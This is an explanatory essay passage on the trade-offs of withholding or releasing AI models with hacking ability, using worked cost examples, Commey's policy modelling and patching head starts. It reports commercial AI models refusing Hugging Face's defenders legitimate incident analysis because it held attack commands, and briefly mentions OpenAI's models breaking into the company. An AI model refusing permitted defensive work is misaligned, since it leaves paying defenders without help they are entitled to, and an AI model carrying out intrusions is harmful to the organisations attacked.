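Withholding spyware involves much less of a trade-off than withholding an AI model. Police may lose a tool for investigating crime, but spyware such as Pegasus isn't used to protect networks. Defenders can use an AI model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so withholding it can hurt them.

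### An example in which the answer flips

Most 2026 estimates put the release of open-weight models four to seven months behind that of closed models, but this lag doesn't measure how long attackers or defenders wait for access. Attackers may steal or distil a closed model before anyone publishes an equivalent, and defenders may lack the hardware or other means to use the equivalent when it appears. Moonshot, for example, recommends 64 chips for its downloadable weights, which a small hospital may not have.

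In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer can either withhold a model or release it today. Attackers who have such a model cause $10 million of damage a month, and defenders who have one prevent $6 million of that. In both of the following cases, an open-weight model with comparable test results appears after six months.

- **Slow attackers:** Defenders need help finding flaws, and the open-weight model is good enough for that. Attackers need a model that can complete long attacks by itself, which takes another year to appear.
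- **Slow defenders:** Attackers get a distilled copy after three months. Defenders work in hospitals whose rules forbid foreign models, and they wait 18 months for an approved one.

| Case | Attackers' wait | Defenders' wait | Damage over two years if withheld | Damage over two years if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attackers | 18 months | 6 months | $24 million | $96 million |
| Slow defenders | 3 months | 18 months | $174 million | $96 million |

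If the developer releases the model, attackers and defenders both have it for 24 months, and the damage is $4 million a month, or $96 million. If the developer withholds it and defenders are slow, attackers are unopposed for 15 months at $10 million a month, followed by six months at $4 million a month, for a total of $174 million. Compared with release, withholding saves $72 million when attackers are slow and adds $78 million in damage when defenders are slow, although the release-date lag is the same in both cases.

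Damage by amateurs could reverse the second result. A release today would give them the model six months before the open-weight equivalent becomes available. If they did more than $13 million of damage in each of those months, withholding the model would again be better, even though it delays defenders far more than it delays sophisticated attackers.

Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards did best in 44% and permanent control in 18%. But the share for permanent control ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the assumptions could vary. Commey also assumes that open release brings more general benefits, such as privacy and competition, which tilts the results towards openness. The percentages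 are therefore weak evidence about any real AI model. The useful part is the list of things to measure, starting with how long each group takes to find a substitute.

### The case for withholding: time to patch

Withholding a model gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can examine it with the same tool. In Commey's formula for this head start, selected defenders put protection in place at rate μ, and attackers find a substitute for the model at rate λ. The chance that a defender finishes before attackers find one and before a public release at time T is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)).

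With Commey's illustrative values, defenders take 4.8 months on average to make repairs. A two-month head start would then succeed 32% of the time and a six-month one 60%. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute first. Faster repairs would raise all three figures. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to check flaws found with AI and pass them to the organisations that need to fix them. The announcement did not include figures for how quickly those organisations make repairs.

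Mythos Preview's partners had access to it about two months before the public got Fable 5, and Fable's filters extended their advantage. Patching was already the bottleneck by May, so the head start probably helped large companies with security teams more than small ones.

Withholding weights is also easier to reverse than releasing them. A developer can release a model a year later if the danger proves small, but it can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. AISI, quoted by The Decoder, describes the risk of misuse from open models as "persistent and irreversible".

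### The case against: defenders shut out

Filters meant to stop attackers from using AI models can also leave defenders without help when they most need it, even defenders who have paid for access. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers after OpenAI's models broke into the company in July 2026. Commey recounts that the commercial AI models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. This is a single case, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused.

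Defenders outside the United States and China face a broader problem because companies in those two countries make the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence to relying on GPS. Despite decades of alliance, the possibility that Washington might deny GPS in a crisis led Europe to build its own system, Galileo. After the June 2026 order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

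Withholding models from allies could eventually make it easier for attackers to find substitutes too, if allies respond by building their own models or paying for open ones. Open weights from China only partly protect allies against being denied access, since Beijing could restrict future releases. A government that has already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep it, but its copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

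Commey suggests two ways to help defenders without a general release. Providers could offer identified incident responders an emergency mode with fewer filters and detailed logs, or operators of critical systems could keep a vetted model on their own computers. The developer can cut off access to an emergency mode, but the mode fails if the developer's service is down or a government has suspended it. A local model avoids that problem, but if its weights are otherwise secret, each operator with a copy gives thieves another place to steal them from.
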